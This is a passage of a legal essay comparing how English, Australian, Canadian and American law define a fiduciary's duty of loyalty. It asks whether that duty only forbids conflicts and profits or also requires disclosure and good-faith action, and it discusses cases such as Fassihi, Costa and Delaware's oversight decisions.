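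Ho and Lee also worried that if a director must do whatever he believes is best for the company, any failure to act on such a belief becomes disloyal, and courts can infer the belief from the circumstances. They proposed a narrower duty, under which a director must not act, or fail to act, when he believes that this will harm the company. Fassihi would be liable under either wording, but the two differ when a director learns of a promising new market and does not bother to mention it. He may be disloyal on Arden's wording if he thought the company would benefit from knowing, but on Ho and Lee's he is disloyal only if he believed his silence would hurt it.

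In *P & V Industries v Porto* (2006), Justice Hollingworth of the Supreme Court of Victoria rejected the decision, criticising Arden's reasoning and her failure to consider contrary decisions elsewhere in the Commonwealth. She held that fiduciary obligations in Australia consist only of the no-conflict and no-profit rules, so a fiduciary has no fiduciary duty to confess past wrongs. Under her ruling, a company in Item's position would have to rely on some other duty to recover its loss.

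In the United Kingdom, Parliament put the duty Arden had relied on into the Companies Act 2006. Section 172 requires a director to do what he in good faith thinks will best promote the company's success for the benefit of all its members. He must also have regard to matters such as the long-term consequences and the interests of employees. Under the Act, courts must interpret the section in line with the older equitable principles. The section is worded as a duty to act, but for twenty years it was unclear what "good faith" required of a director who sincerely believed he knew best.

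The Supreme Court answered in July 2026. The shareholders in a holding company for creative businesses had agreed with the company to work in good faith towards selling it by the end of 2019. The board left the sale to its chairman, Mr Costa. He thought a later sale would raise far more, so he kept the other directors out of the process, misled them about its progress and gave the company's advisers instructions that did not involve a sale in 2019. The sale was delayed, and the pandemic then destroyed the prospect of a good one. The trial judge found that Costa had sincerely believed he was acting in the company's best interests, and concluded that he had not broken section 172.

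In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Francesco Costa (Appellant)* (2026), Lord Briggs, with whom the other four judges agreed, held that Costa had breached his duty as a director. Costa's lawyers argued that "in good faith" describes only how a director forms his view, which leaves him free to pursue it by any means. Lord Briggs accepted that the grammar might favour them, but he read the words as governing conduct too, because that was more consistent with earlier law and because the alternative would be "a recipe for chaos and paralysis" in company boards. Courts still defer to a director's genuine judgement about what is good for the business, but not to his judgement about whether his way of pursuing it is loyal. Costa had to buy out the shareholder who sued him, at the value of its shares at the end of 2019.

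Lord Briggs quoted Arden's reasoning in *Fassihi* at length, applied it to section 172, and added that a director who disagrees with the board must tell his colleagues his view. A unanimous Supreme Court therefore stated a positive duty, but the result did not depend on it. Costa had actively misled the board and had used the power it gave him to defeat the purpose for which he held it, which Briggs said also breached another section. Briggs also quoted a judge who, following Arden, had said the breach lay in carrying out forbidden acts "without first disclosing the intention to do them". That sentence is compatible with the proscriptive reading. *Fassihi* remains the stronger authority for a duty to speak, because the breach that caused the loss in that case was silence.

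### Powers used for the wrong reasons

Courts also control how fiduciaries use their powers, even if there is no conflict and no profit. In *Eclairs v JKX* (2015), the directors of an oil company feared that two shareholders were trying to gain control of it cheaply. The company's constitution let the directors suspend the votes of shareholders who did not properly answer questions about who had an interest in their shares. The directors used this power shortly before the annual meeting to stop the two from voting there. The UK Supreme Court held that the power existed to get answers, not to influence votes, and that the directors had used it improperly even though they thought the company would benefit.

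*Pitt v Holt* (2013) concerned poor deliberation rather than a bad motive. Mrs Pitt managed the affairs of her husband, who had suffered a serious brain injury, and put his compensation into a trust without anyone considering the inheritance tax. The Supreme Court held that a court may set aside a fiduciary's decision for ignoring something relevant only if the lapse was a breach of fiduciary duty. Mrs Pitt had committed no breach because she had relied on professional advice, but the court set the trust aside on the separate ground of mistake.

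Smith relies on both cases for his claim that a fiduciary must use his powers in what he believes to be the principal's best interests. He derives some familiar rules from the same idea. A fiduciary generally cannot delegate his powers, and he cannot promise in advance how he will use them, because in either case he would not be using his own judgement when the decision came. The cases do not all fit the claim equally well. *Eclairs* supports judicial control of the directors' purposes, but the directors there may well have satisfied a test that asked only what they believed was best. In *Pitt*, the court treated inadequate thought as a possible breach of fiduciary duty, although the Court of Appeal had separated carelessness from disloyalty in *Mothew*. The Supreme Court may have been using "fiduciary" in its looser sense in *Pitt*.

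The Australian litigation over the Bell Group shows why it matters whether a duty is classed as fiduciary. In 1990, when the group's companies were in deep financial trouble, their directors gave the group's banks security over assets for loans that had been unsecured. When the companies collapsed, the banks stood ahead of other creditors, and the liquidators sued them. To hold the banks liable as accomplices, the liquidators had to show that the directors' duties to act in each company's best interests and to use their powers for proper purposes were fiduciary. In 2012 the Court of Appeal of Western Australia accepted that they were, even though these duties are wider than the two prohibitions. The High Court, which had endorsed the negative doctrine, gave the banks permission to appeal, but the parties settled before it could rule on the conflict.

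Some Australian lawyers think this stretches the word too far. The judge Roderick Meagher and his co-author Maroya gave such duties a dismissive name in the title of their 2003 article, *Crypto-Fiduciary Duties*. A good argument for their side is that a lender who sells a defaulting borrower's house must also use his power of sale in good faith and for its proper purpose, yet he is not a fiduciary, because he sells to get his own money back. So a duty to use a power for its proper purpose is not necessarily a duty of loyalty. Smith can answer that the lender, unlike a trustee, may prefer his own interests. That supports his narrower claim that a fiduciary must use his powers for the principal, but it gives less support to treating every rule about proper purposes as a rule about loyalty.

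### Is disclosure a duty, or only a way to get consent?

In *Maguire v Makaronis* (1997), the High Court of Australia held that two solicitors had broken their fiduciary duty to a couple who were buying a poultry farm. The solicitors had acted for the couple on the purchase and had also lent them money on a mortgage, without properly explaining that they were the lenders. The couple could undo the mortgage, but only if they repaid the loan with interest. In the majority's view, a fiduciary has a duty not to be in an unauthorised conflict, and disclosure is how he obtains the consent that keeps him from breaking that duty. The majority therefore did not describe the breach as a failure to disclose.

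Smith makes five objections to this account. One of his own examples helps to test them. In it, a landowner asks an agent to sell her land, and the agent's brother offers to buy it.

Smith says that, on the High Court's account, the agent seems to have broken his duty by hearing his brother's offer, because from that moment he was in a conflict. Yet he could not have stopped his brother from making it. If he then tells the owner and she refuses to sell to the brother, it is hard to say what wrong he did, or that she has consented to it. This is a good objection to the wording, but it does not apply to a rule that forbids the agent to use his power to sell while he is in a conflict, unless the owner consents. Under that rule he can listen to the offer, as long as he does not accept it. Smith also solves the puzzle by tying the conflict rules to the use of powers, which does not require a positive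 duty.

But the careful prohibition does not cover every failure to act that harms the owner. Suppose the brother offers £320,000 and the best other offer is £300,000. The agent doesn't mention his brother's offer because he is embarrassed, and he sells to the other buyer. He has gained nothing and has not used his power in his brother's favour, but the owner is £20,000 worse off. Smith notes that an agent selling land must pass on every offer anyway. The owner therefore has a claim on either reading, and the dispute here is whether the duty to pass on offers is part of loyalty or only part of the job the agent agreed to do.

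Smith next objects that the account is artificial, and he compares it with insurance. Under the traditional common law, someone buying insurance must tell the insurer everything relevant to the risk. Nobody would describe this duty as a ban on being insured by a company that does not know the risk, with disclosure as a way to avoid breaking the ban. Smith thinks that only a prior commitment to the negative doctrine would lead anyone to describe a fiduciary's disclosure in that way. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because the insurer's traditional remedy when a customer keeps quiet is to escape from the contract, and English courts have refused to award damages for the silence itself. In practice, then, customers had to disclose to keep a secure contract, which is close to what the High Court said about fiduciaries.

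Smith also objects that the High Court's account explains only the disclosure of conflicts and profits, so a fiduciary's other duties to disclose need separate explanations. An agent who sells to a stranger instead of his brother must still tell the owner about the sale, though he has no conflict. A trustee must tell beneficiaries that they have a trust, and after *Fassihi* an English director must disclose his own breach even when it is too late to prevent it. Smith explains all of these duties with one principle, that anyone who acts for another person must answer to that person for what he does.

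The objection is strong for routine duties such as reporting. An unpaid agent must report even if he has no contract, so a defender of the negative doctrine cannot always trace the duty to contract. The defender would then have to say that the duty arises from the relationship but is not a duty of loyalty. That position is coherent, but it leaves the label "loyalty" with little meaning. The example of confession supports the objection less well, because Australian courts need not explain a duty that the judge in *Porto* refused to recognise.

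An agent who offers to buy the principal's land himself must tell her what he knows about its value, for instance that a planned railway station will double the price, even though she can already see that their interests are opposed. Smith argues that a rule against conflicts could explain only why the agent has to disclose the conflict, not why he has to disclose the station. Smith anticipates the reply that she cannot give informed consent to the deal without knowing about the station, and asks why she is entitled to that information in the first place. The reply seems more persuasive than Smith's objection. The danger in letting the agent buy is that he will use what he learned while working for her against her, so a rule that lets him buy only with her informed consent would naturally require him to tell her about the station.

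The last objection concerns losses. Suppose this time that the principal wants to buy land, and the agent buys his brother's land for her at a fair price of £300,000 without mentioning the relationship. The market then falls, and the land is worth £200,000. A court decides whether a wrong caused the loss by imagining the same events without the wrong. If the wrong was the conflict, the court imagines that the seller was a stranger. The principal would still have bought the land and lost £100,000, so the conflict did not cause the loss. If the wrong was the agent's silence, the court imagines that he had told her about the relationship. She would have refused to buy and lost nothing. Smith shows that claimants in such cases argue that the wrong was the silence. In *Swindle v Harrison* (1997), all three English appeal judges identified the wrong as non-disclosure, although the client's claim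 failed because she could not show that it had caused her loss.

A careful defender of the view that loyalty only forbids can reach the same figure. If the agent may not buy from his brother without the principal's consent, he must either ask her, in which case she refuses, or not buy. Either way she avoids the £100,000 loss, unless she would have bought the same land through somebody else. But this reply does not work for *Fassihi*, where obeying the prohibition meant not approaching Isograph, and Item would still have lost its contract. *Fassihi* is the only example in which no rewording of the prohibitions lets the principal recover its loss, so anyone who thinks the decision was right has to accept a duty to speak.

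### Whether directors should have to confess

There are reasons to doubt that the decision was right. Beth Nosworthy, an Australian company lawyer, and others have argued against a fiduciary duty of disclosure for directors. A duty to confess adds a second breach to almost every secret breach, since a director who is cheating his company will rarely say so. It can also make him liable for losses that the cheating itself did not cause, as Fassihi was. Ho and Lee accept the first point but regard it as an advantage, because a director who escapes liability under the conflict rules will still be liable for his silence. On the second, they answer that a director who knowingly conceals something harmful to the company has chosen to act against its interests, so a court that holds him liable is not second-guessing a business decision.

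Ho and Lee also doubt that whether a duty is positive or negative should decide whether it is fiduciary. They would look at the nature of the duty rather than its form. For example, their proposed duty to "refrain from" knowingly harming the company sounds like a prohibition, but it would have required Fassihi to speak. Likewise, a solicitor who acts for both sides of a deal, with their consent, may have to tell one client something to stay loyal to her, even though he owes the other a duty to keep it secret.

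The contrast is still worth keeping because it marks a practical difference. A fiduciary can obey the two prohibitions by staying away from certain deals, but he cannot always obey Ho and Lee's duty that way, so it is a duty to act, however they word it. Their argument does show that a lawyer cannot classify a duty by its grammar and has to ask whether someone could break it by doing nothing.

### The Canadian limit

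Canadian courts accept positive fiduciary duties, as *McInerney* shows, but they have refused to adopt an unlimited one. In *KLB v British Columbia* (2003), four siblings sued the provincial government over abuse they suffered in two foster homes in the 1960s. Government workers had been careless in choosing and supervising the homes, but most of the negligence claims were filed too late. The siblings also argued that the government, standing in the place of a parent, had breached a fiduciary duty to act in their best interests.

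The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, holding that the workers had been negligent but not disloyal. Chief Justice McLachlin accepted that the government was a fiduciary, but said its duty was to act loyally and not to put its own or others' interests ahead of the children's in a way that abused their trust. She thought a general duty to act in a child's best interests would be unworkable as a legal standard, because people often disagree about what is best for a child and parents have to balance one child's needs against those of the rest of the family. It would also make parents liable whenever things turned out badly, even if they had done nothing wrong.

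This test reads much like a prohibition, and Australian lawyers could accept most of it. But it does not contradict *Fassihi*, because the two courts considered different standards. The children asked the court to measure the government's conduct against what was in fact best for them. Arden's duty depends on what the director believes is best, so a director who honestly misjudges the company's interests does not break it. The Canadian court's objection about liability without fault does not apply to a fiduciary who knows what his principal needs to hear and keeps quiet. Its other objection still partly applies, since a trustee or parent with several people to look after may know what would help one of them and have good reason not to do it.

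## What does American law mean by acting loyally for the principal's benefit?

Canada's Supreme Court thought that judges could not enforce a general duty to act in a child's best interests, but the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law includes a duty that sounds much the same. Under section 8.01, an agent must "act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency relationship". The 1958 edition had a stronger rule, quoted by the judges in the Nebraska case *Allied Securities, Inc. v. Clocker*, that an agent must act "solely" for the principal's benefit.

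This wording matters only if it allows an American court to reach a result that an English or Australian court could not reach under the no-conflict and no-profit rules.

### One general duty and four prohibitions

After section 8.01, the American Law Institute lists four specific duties of loyalty, and all of them are prohibitions. An agent may not take a material benefit from an outsider through his position, deal with the principal as an adverse party, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for himself or anyone else. These duties forbid much the same conduct as the English rules. The principal can give informed consent, but only to a specific act, or to a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course.

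Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who served as the restatement's Reporter, or chief drafter, calls section 8.01 the principle that unites the four prohibitions. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, she classes most of an agent's positive duties separately, as duties of performance. These include care and diligence, obeying lawful instructions, staying within the authority the principal gave, and passing on relevant facts. This is close to Lord Justice Millett's scheme in *Mothew*, which does not treat a solicitor's incompetence as disloyalty. The official comment on section 8.01, quoted in DeMott's *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), also justifies the duty as protection, because an agency exposes the principal to "the risk of self-interested action by the agent".

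So the general duty adds less than its wording suggests, but it does affect, for example, how an agent should read instructions. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) discusses a jockey whom a racehorse owner pays $500 to ride her horse. A gambler secretly promises him $5,000 if the horse wins, and it does. The jockey has been disloyal, although he and the owner both wanted to win. The owner might also have wanted to spare the horse for later races, and a jockey with $5,000 at stake could easily read her instructions as a demand to win at any cost. He should have read them in the way he reasonably believed she would want at the time.

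"Benefit" therefore means the principal's interests as she sees them. DeMott contrasts an agent, who extends the principal's reach and stays under her control, with fiduciaries who substitute their own judgement for the beneficiary's. An agent who is sure he knows better cannot rely on section 8.01 to override a lawful instruction, and his duty to stay within his authority limits the means he may use to pursue her advantage. With these limits, the prescriptive reading avoids much of what made its unlimited version look absurd.

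The general duty also covers some conduct that breaks none of the four prohibitions. An agent can resign at any time, but DeMott argues that an agent who deliberately stops work without telling the principal is disloyal. The principal may miss deadlines because she believes someone is looking after the matter, and the law may treat her as knowing facts that only the agent knows. Smith's example of the trustee who stays home with the blinds drawn is nearly the same, and DeMott reaches the same answer. DeMott cites *Maples v Thomas* (2012), in which two lawyers for a prisoner on death row left their firm without telling him, and he missed the deadline for an appeal. The US Supreme Court held that he was not bound by their failure, because they had stopped representing him. The case supports DeMott's argument only indirectly, since the court was not deciding whether the lawyers were liable to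 him for disloyalty.

### Disclosure without the loyalty label

An agent must make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's duties, unless this would breach a superior duty to someone else or the principal has said she does not want them. DeMott classes this as a duty of performance, but her examples show how closely it is tied to loyalty. In 1926 the law professor Warren Seavey bought a house in Nebraska for $500 more than the seller's minimum price, and the estate agent kept the $500. If the agent was acting for the seller, he had plainly taken the seller's money. If he was acting only for Seavey, the conflict is harder to see, because Seavey had paid what he offered. In that case, the agent's wrong was not telling Seavey the minimum price so that he could keep the difference.

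The duty extends to the agent's own conduct. In *Amalgamated Bank v Yahoo!* (2016), a Delaware judge found that Yahoo's chief executive might have broken her duties when hiring her second-in-command, by departing from the board's instructions and withholding information about changes to his pay. The case concerned a shareholder's right to inspect company records, so the judge did not have to decide whether she was liable. Still, an officer in the position of the English director in *Fassihi* would probably have had to speak up in America too, and a court could have said so without stretching the idea of loyalty.

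These duties apply only where there is an agency. DeMott describes *Johnson v Priceline.com*, which concerned a service that let customers bid for hotel rooms. Priceline accepted a bid only when it could get the room for less, and kept the difference without telling the customer. The customers argued that Priceline was their travel agent and had taken a secret profit. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013 because the customers had no control over how Priceline dealt with the hotels. Even where there is an agency, a contract can put some activities outside it. A stockbroker who lends money to a client may sell the client's shares to protect the loan when their agreement allows it, because he is then acting as her creditor.

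### "Solely" and "exclusive purpose"

American statutes on trusts and pensions use stronger words. Section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, requires a trustee to administer the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". Massachusetts (*Mass. General Laws c.203E § 802*) and West Virginia (the West Virginia Legislature's *Duty of loyalty*) enacted the same sentence. The next subsection lets a beneficiary undo transactions that a trustee made for his own account or under a conflict of interest. The duties to invest prudently and to keep beneficiaries informed are in separate sections.

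"Solely" bars a trustee from serving interests other than the beneficiaries', but it does not specify how hard he must work for them. Suppose a trustee keeps $1 million in an account that pays 1% when equally safe accounts pay 4%, which costs the trust $30,000 a year. If the bank is paying him to keep the money there, he has broken section 802. If he never checked the rates, he has been imprudent. If he checked, saw the better rate and didn't bother to move the money, a lawyer could call him imprudent or, because he arguably put his own leisure first, disloyal. The beneficiaries can recover the $30,000 in all three cases, so the label matters little in trust law.

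The federal pensions statute of 1974, known as ERISA, requires fiduciaries to act solely in the interest of a plan's members and "for the exclusive purpose" of providing benefits and paying reasonable expenses. It too has a separate duty of prudence and a list of forbidden transactions. In the leading case on the phrase, *Donovan v Bierwirth* (1982), LTV had offered $45 a share for control of Grumman, an aircraft maker. The trustees of Grumman's pension plan, who were also Grumman executives, refused to sell the plan's shares and bought more than a million others at around $38. The price fell once the bid failed. A federal appeal court upheld an order restraining the trustees because, as executives who wanted to defeat the bid, they had not inquired carefully enough into whether the purchase was good for the members. But the judges accepted that trustees may make a choice that also helps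 the employer if they first investigate carefully and impartially. The exclusive purpose requirement therefore concerns trustees' reasons and does not oblige them to find the best investment. In *Bierwirth*, the court doubted those reasons because the trustees had a conflict of interest.

### How knowing neglect became disloyal in Delaware

American judges have turned the positive wording into liability in company law. Delaware's judges matter most because many of the largest American companies are incorporated there. Delaware directors owe duties of care and loyalty, and courts presume they have fulfilled both unless a claimant shows otherwise. Since 1986, Delaware has let a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of care, but not for disloyalty or acts that are not in good faith. Most large companies adopted such a clause, so shareholders seeking damages from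 inattentive directors then had to show something worse than carelessness.

*Caremark* (1996) supplied the theory that directors can be liable for failing to oversee their company. Shareholders of a healthcare company blamed its board for not noticing alleged illegal payments to doctors, over which the company had paid about $250 million. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement because he thought their case was weak. But he said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention, and that a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight could make them liable. He didn't clearly say whether this was a duty of care or of loyalty.

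In *Guttman v Huang* (2003), shareholders of the chipmaker Nvidia alleged that directors had sold shares while the company's accounts were wrong and had failed to supervise the accounting. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine dismissed the claim, largely because the complaint contained almost nothing about what the directors had known or done. But he explained that a director who knows she is not doing her job is disloyal, and he added in a footnote that a director cannot act loyally without a good-faith belief that her actions are in the corporation's best interest. This reasoning did not affect the result, but it moved the *Caremark* duty of oversight from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty.

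*Disney* (2006) concerned the hiring of Michael Ovitz as president. He left after 14 months with a package worth about $130 million. The directors won at trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment. The court also held that directors act in bad faith if they intend to harm the company or intentionally neglect their responsibilities, but not if they are merely grossly negligent. In the passage on good faith that Open Casebook reproduces from the opinion, the court gives three examples of how a director can fail to act in good faith: acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and deliberately failing to act despite a known duty. The court also describes good faith as requiring "a true faithfulness and devotion" to the company and its shareholders, which is among the most affirmative language judges have used about loyalty.

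*Stone v Ritter* (2006) settled that good faith is part of loyalty. The Delaware Supreme Court also held that loyalty is not confined to conflicts of interest. Directors are disloyal if they knowingly fail in their duty, either by setting up no reporting system at all or by consciously failing to monitor the one they have. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions by two fraudsters. Its directors won because they had a reasonable reporting system.

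In the following example, a board member at a food company receives a report of contamination. The company's charter excuses carelessness.

| What the director does | Duty broken | Can the company recover damages from him? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a clean-up, which fails | None | No |
| Runs a serious and unjustified risk, but thinks he is doing his job | Care | No |
| Knows that his job requires him to act, and does nothing | Loyalty | Yes |
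| Blocks the clean-up to protect his bonus | Loyalty | Yes |

An Australian judge applying *Breen* would find disloyalty only in the last row. The director in the third row has gained nothing and has no competing interest. Delaware law still treats him as disloyal because he knows he is failing to do his duty, so a claimant must prove that knowledge as well as his knowledge of the danger.

### Did *Stone* change the duty or only its name?

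Strine defended the result outside court. He and three co-authors argued in *Loyalty's Core Demand* (2009), published in a law journal the following year, that good faith is the defining element of loyalty. According to Delaware Litigation's *Article on Good Faith in Corporate Law* (2009), a lawyer's note on the paper, they argued that loyalty had traditionally covered much more than personal financial gain. On their account, it forbids directors to act for unlawful purposes and also requires them to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's affairs and its compliance with law.

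Strine was defending his own judgment in *Guttman*, but Christopher Bruner, a company-law professor, had independently argued that good faith should be part of loyalty because a separate duty of good faith would have no content of its own. In *Is the Corporate Director's Duty of Care a "Fiduciary" Duty?*, Bruner notes that *Stone* adopted the view Strine had advocated for years. The redundancy argument is stronger than it may look, because a director who deliberately ignores his job does not honestly intend to serve the company, and it is hard to call him loyal in any ordinary sense.

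Andrew Gold, another law professor, was more worried. He presented *Stone* as a change and warned that it could be a dramatic one, because nobody could be sure what good faith included. He pointed to *Desimone v Barrows* (2007), in which a Delaware court indicated that directors who knowingly exceed their authority are disloyal even if their motives are not selfish. In the same way, a director who breaks the law to make money for the company might be disloyal to it. Delaware courts have accepted this conclusion. In *Massey Energy* (2011), which followed a mine explosion, the judge said that a fiduciary cannot be loyal to a Delaware company by knowingly causing it to profit from breaking the law.

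Each side is partly right. The duty is old, since English directors also had to act in good faith for the company long before *Stone*, and Lady Justice Arden relied on that duty in *Fassihi*. But shareholders could now threaten directors with damages for disloyalty even when the directors had no conflict of interest. Gold was also right that the category would grow, but the later cases do not support a fear that it would come to cover ordinary business mistakes.

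### What a claimant has to prove

A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must first explain why the board cannot decide whether to sue. Usually this means showing, with specific facts, that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Most oversight claims are decided at this stage, before anyone has given evidence in court.

In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a claim that the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had been disloyal in failing to oversee food safety. Three people had died in 2015 after eating the company's contaminated ice cream. Blue Bell followed some food-safety rules, but the complaint alleged that its board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no system requiring managers to report problems. Strine, by then Chief Justice, wrote for the court that a board must make a good-faith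 effort to be careful and is disloyal if it makes none. A director who makes that effort can therefore fall short of care without being disloyal.

In the *McDonald's* litigation (2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the oversight duty to company officers. He allowed a claim against the former head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Five weeks later, he dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded once warnings reached them. Courts presume that such a response is loyal, even if it works badly.

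After two Boeing crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a court allowed shareholders' claim against the board to proceed, and the case was settled for $237.5 million and reforms that included a new safety committee. In January 2024 a panel blew off another Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts, and the shareholders sued again. The judge, Morgan Zurn, dismissed the new claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Managers had reported defects, missing records and loose debris, and their plans to deal with each. Zurn held that these reports had not put the directors on notice of continuing violations of law or of a serious trauma that required them to act.

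The different outcomes of the two claims fit a legal test based on effort, but they also show that the test is a weak protection for the principal. A board can satisfy it with committees and regular reports, and the problems in those reports can still harm passengers and shareholders. Zurn would reply that judges who know how things turned out are badly placed to decide how much effort was enough. She contrasted commercial risks, which involve shades of grey, with legal rules, which directors can more easily know they are breaking.

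That difference helps to explain *Illumina* (October 2026). Directors of a biotechnology company completed an acquisition despite an order from European regulators to wait, which led to a fine of about €432 million and, the shareholders said, $3.09 billion in other costs. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims* (2026) explains that the court dismissed the case. The regulators turned out to have had no jurisdiction, and the directors had acted on legal advice that the order did not bind them. They had taken a legal risk, which is different from knowingly breaking the law, even when it costs billions.

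### How often claimants succeed

Lawyers describe trends in oversight cases more often than they count the cases. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), courts refused to dismiss several oversight claims in the two years after *Marchand*, but since 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, has dismissed claims against the directors of several companies and let some others proceed. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) concludes that a shareholder must allege "fairly extreme facts". Both firms advise companies and have some reason to stress how well directors are protected, but the decisions broadly support their accounts.

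Some oversight claims still go forward. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports that in September 2025 a court let most of the claims proceed against former directors and officers of a drug company, who were accused of having no proper system for overseeing compliance with federal drug rules. In January 2026, another claim went ahead against directors and a chief executive over sexual misconduct, which Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) calls a rare basis for such lawsuits.

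Cases that survive a motion to dismiss usually settle. The case over Facebook's dealings with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained users' data, settled on the second day of trial in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026). Insurers often pay, so even a large settlement may cost the directors themselves little. Blue Bell's directors went to trial, and in March 2026 theirs became the first oversight trial to finish, thirty years after *Caremark*. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a victory for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about how the company reported problems had surprised the court.

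Bad faith is also hard to prove in other settings. The family-owned grocery chain Market Basket dismissed its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas, in 2025, and he claimed that the directors had acted disloyally. Grocery Dive reports that Vice Chancellor Laster ruled against him in April 2026 because Demoulas had to prove that a majority of the directors acted in bad faith and failed to do so.

### The honest but unambitious fiduciary

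If loyalty required fiduciaries to advance the principal's interests, an honest fiduciary who settles for too little should sometimes breach it. *Lyondell v Ryan* (2009) is a good test. In May 2007 the directors of Lyondell, a chemical company, learned that a potential buyer had acquired a right to a large block of its shares. They decided to wait and see. When an offer of $48 a share arrived two months later, they approved a $13 billion sale within about a week, without looking for other buyers. A lower court thought they might have knowingly neglected their duty to seek the best price. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed and ended the case in the directors' favour. It distinguished a flawed effort from a conscious disregard of duty, and added that the question was not whether the directors had done everything they should have.

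Recent decisions are consistent with this. In June 2026 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick dismissed a shareholder's claim against a biotechnology company's board for dropping a planned public share sale, which he argued had been the company's best course. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026) quotes her as writing that a shareholder's disagreement with the board "does not, standing alone, rebut" the presumption of good faith. In *Marchner v B. Riley Financial*, the subject of Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith*, the court refused to treat a failed investment as disloyalty. None of the Delaware decisions discussed here held an honest but unambitious fiduciary disloyal, and the reasoning of *Disney* and *Lyondell* rules out such a holding. An ordinary agent who is honest but unambitious might breach his duty of diligence, but that is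 a duty of performance rather than loyalty.

The positive wording is more useful against people who work hard for the wrong person. The two founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, held special shares that gave them a majority of the votes, but their share of the votes fell from 60% in 2021 to 50.3% in June 2026. A committee of three directors approved a plan to preserve their control. The committee held 18 meetings, hired advisers and kept detailed minutes. However, National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* reports that members also used a messaging app that automatically deleted their messages, and that they pursued only one structure after a founder said he "loved" it. In October 2026 Vice Chancellor Laster temporarily blocked the plan. According to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*, he found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the committee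 had acted to appease the founders instead of advancing the company's interests.

Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Provides Amended Section 144 Analysis* explains that the founders had won every argument about the wording of the statute that protects such deals. Under the statute, a court can neither award damages nor undo a deal if directors without a conflict approve it "in good faith and without gross negligence" and meet the statute's other conditions. The shareholders could therefore argue only that the committee members had not acted in good faith. Prohibitions aimed at the committee members' own interests would not have helped the shareholders, but Smith's middle position would, because it condemns a fiduciary who uses his powers for the wrong reasons.

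This ruling is provisional. On 3 November 2026 the Court of Chancery sent the case to the Delaware Supreme Court to decide whether *Disney* still governs good faith under the amended statute, and whether judges should assess the directors together or one by one (Mayer Brown, *Cloudflare*, 2026). In *Good Faith in Corporate Law*, Licht (2025) doubts that a single theory could answer such questions. He thinks good faith has both subjective and objective elements, and that cases about controlling shareholders need a balance of the two.

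### How different is England?

Some of the contrast is clearly just a difference in labels. English judges treat a director's duty to report his own misconduct as part of loyalty, while DeMott treats an agent's duty to report as part of performance, and Mr Fassihi would probably be liable under either classification. Delaware has a clear rule on knowing neglect, while England has mostly general statements. But a director who deliberately ignores his company's affairs can hardly claim to be doing what he believes will promote its success, so he would probably break section 172 of the Companies Act 2006. Australian law differs more, since its judges would hold this director liable for breaking some other duty.

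Mr Costa's case is harder to compare. His sincerity did not excuse misleading his fellow directors, but in Delaware an honest purpose is a strong answer to an accusation of bad faith, which usually depends on whether the director knew he was neglecting his duty. Costa would still be in difficulty there, since he could hardly have thought that a chairman may deceive his board, but the argument against him would have to rest on what he knew.

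Whether a breach counts as disloyalty or just carelessness does matter for remedies. DeMott says that an American principal seeking compensation for disloyalty need not prove that she would have avoided the loss with a loyal agent. She has to show only that the disloyalty was a substantial factor in causing it. An abandoned client therefore has an easier case if she can call her agent disloyal.

The largest practical difference between English and American law is that American companies often have less protection against an honest director's incompetence, even though American directors owe "true faithfulness and devotion". Section 232 of the Companies Act 2006 voids any provision that exempts a director from liability to his company for negligence, so an English company can sue a director who was honest but careless, although shareholders seldom do so on its behalf. In Delaware, the company's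 charter will usually bar a claim for damages on the same facts.

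## Why should loyalty stop at prohibitions, or go further?

Courts in different countries disagree about how far loyalty extends, and counting their decisions will not show which of them is right. Smith argues that in private law the reason for a duty helps determine who owes it and what it requires. If the law forbids conflicts only to prevent cheating, loyalty may require nothing more than avoiding them. If it forbids them because a fiduciary works for someone else, that relationship may also create other duties.

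Three of his examples help test the competing reasons. The trustee who stays home with the blinds drawn and the client who tells his lawyer, "Give me all your money", were mentioned earlier. In the third, a friend phones a managing director one Friday lunchtime and invites her to play golf that afternoon. She is also a senior employee, and taking the afternoon off would break her duties as an employee.

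Some of these examples test a theory better than others. Nobody thinks that the lawyer has to pay, or that the director has done wrong just by answering the phone, so a theory that implies either needs repair. Lawyers disagree about whether the idle trustee is disloyal, so his case shows what a theory's supporters have to accept but cannot refute the theory by itself.

### Prohibitions as protection for other duties

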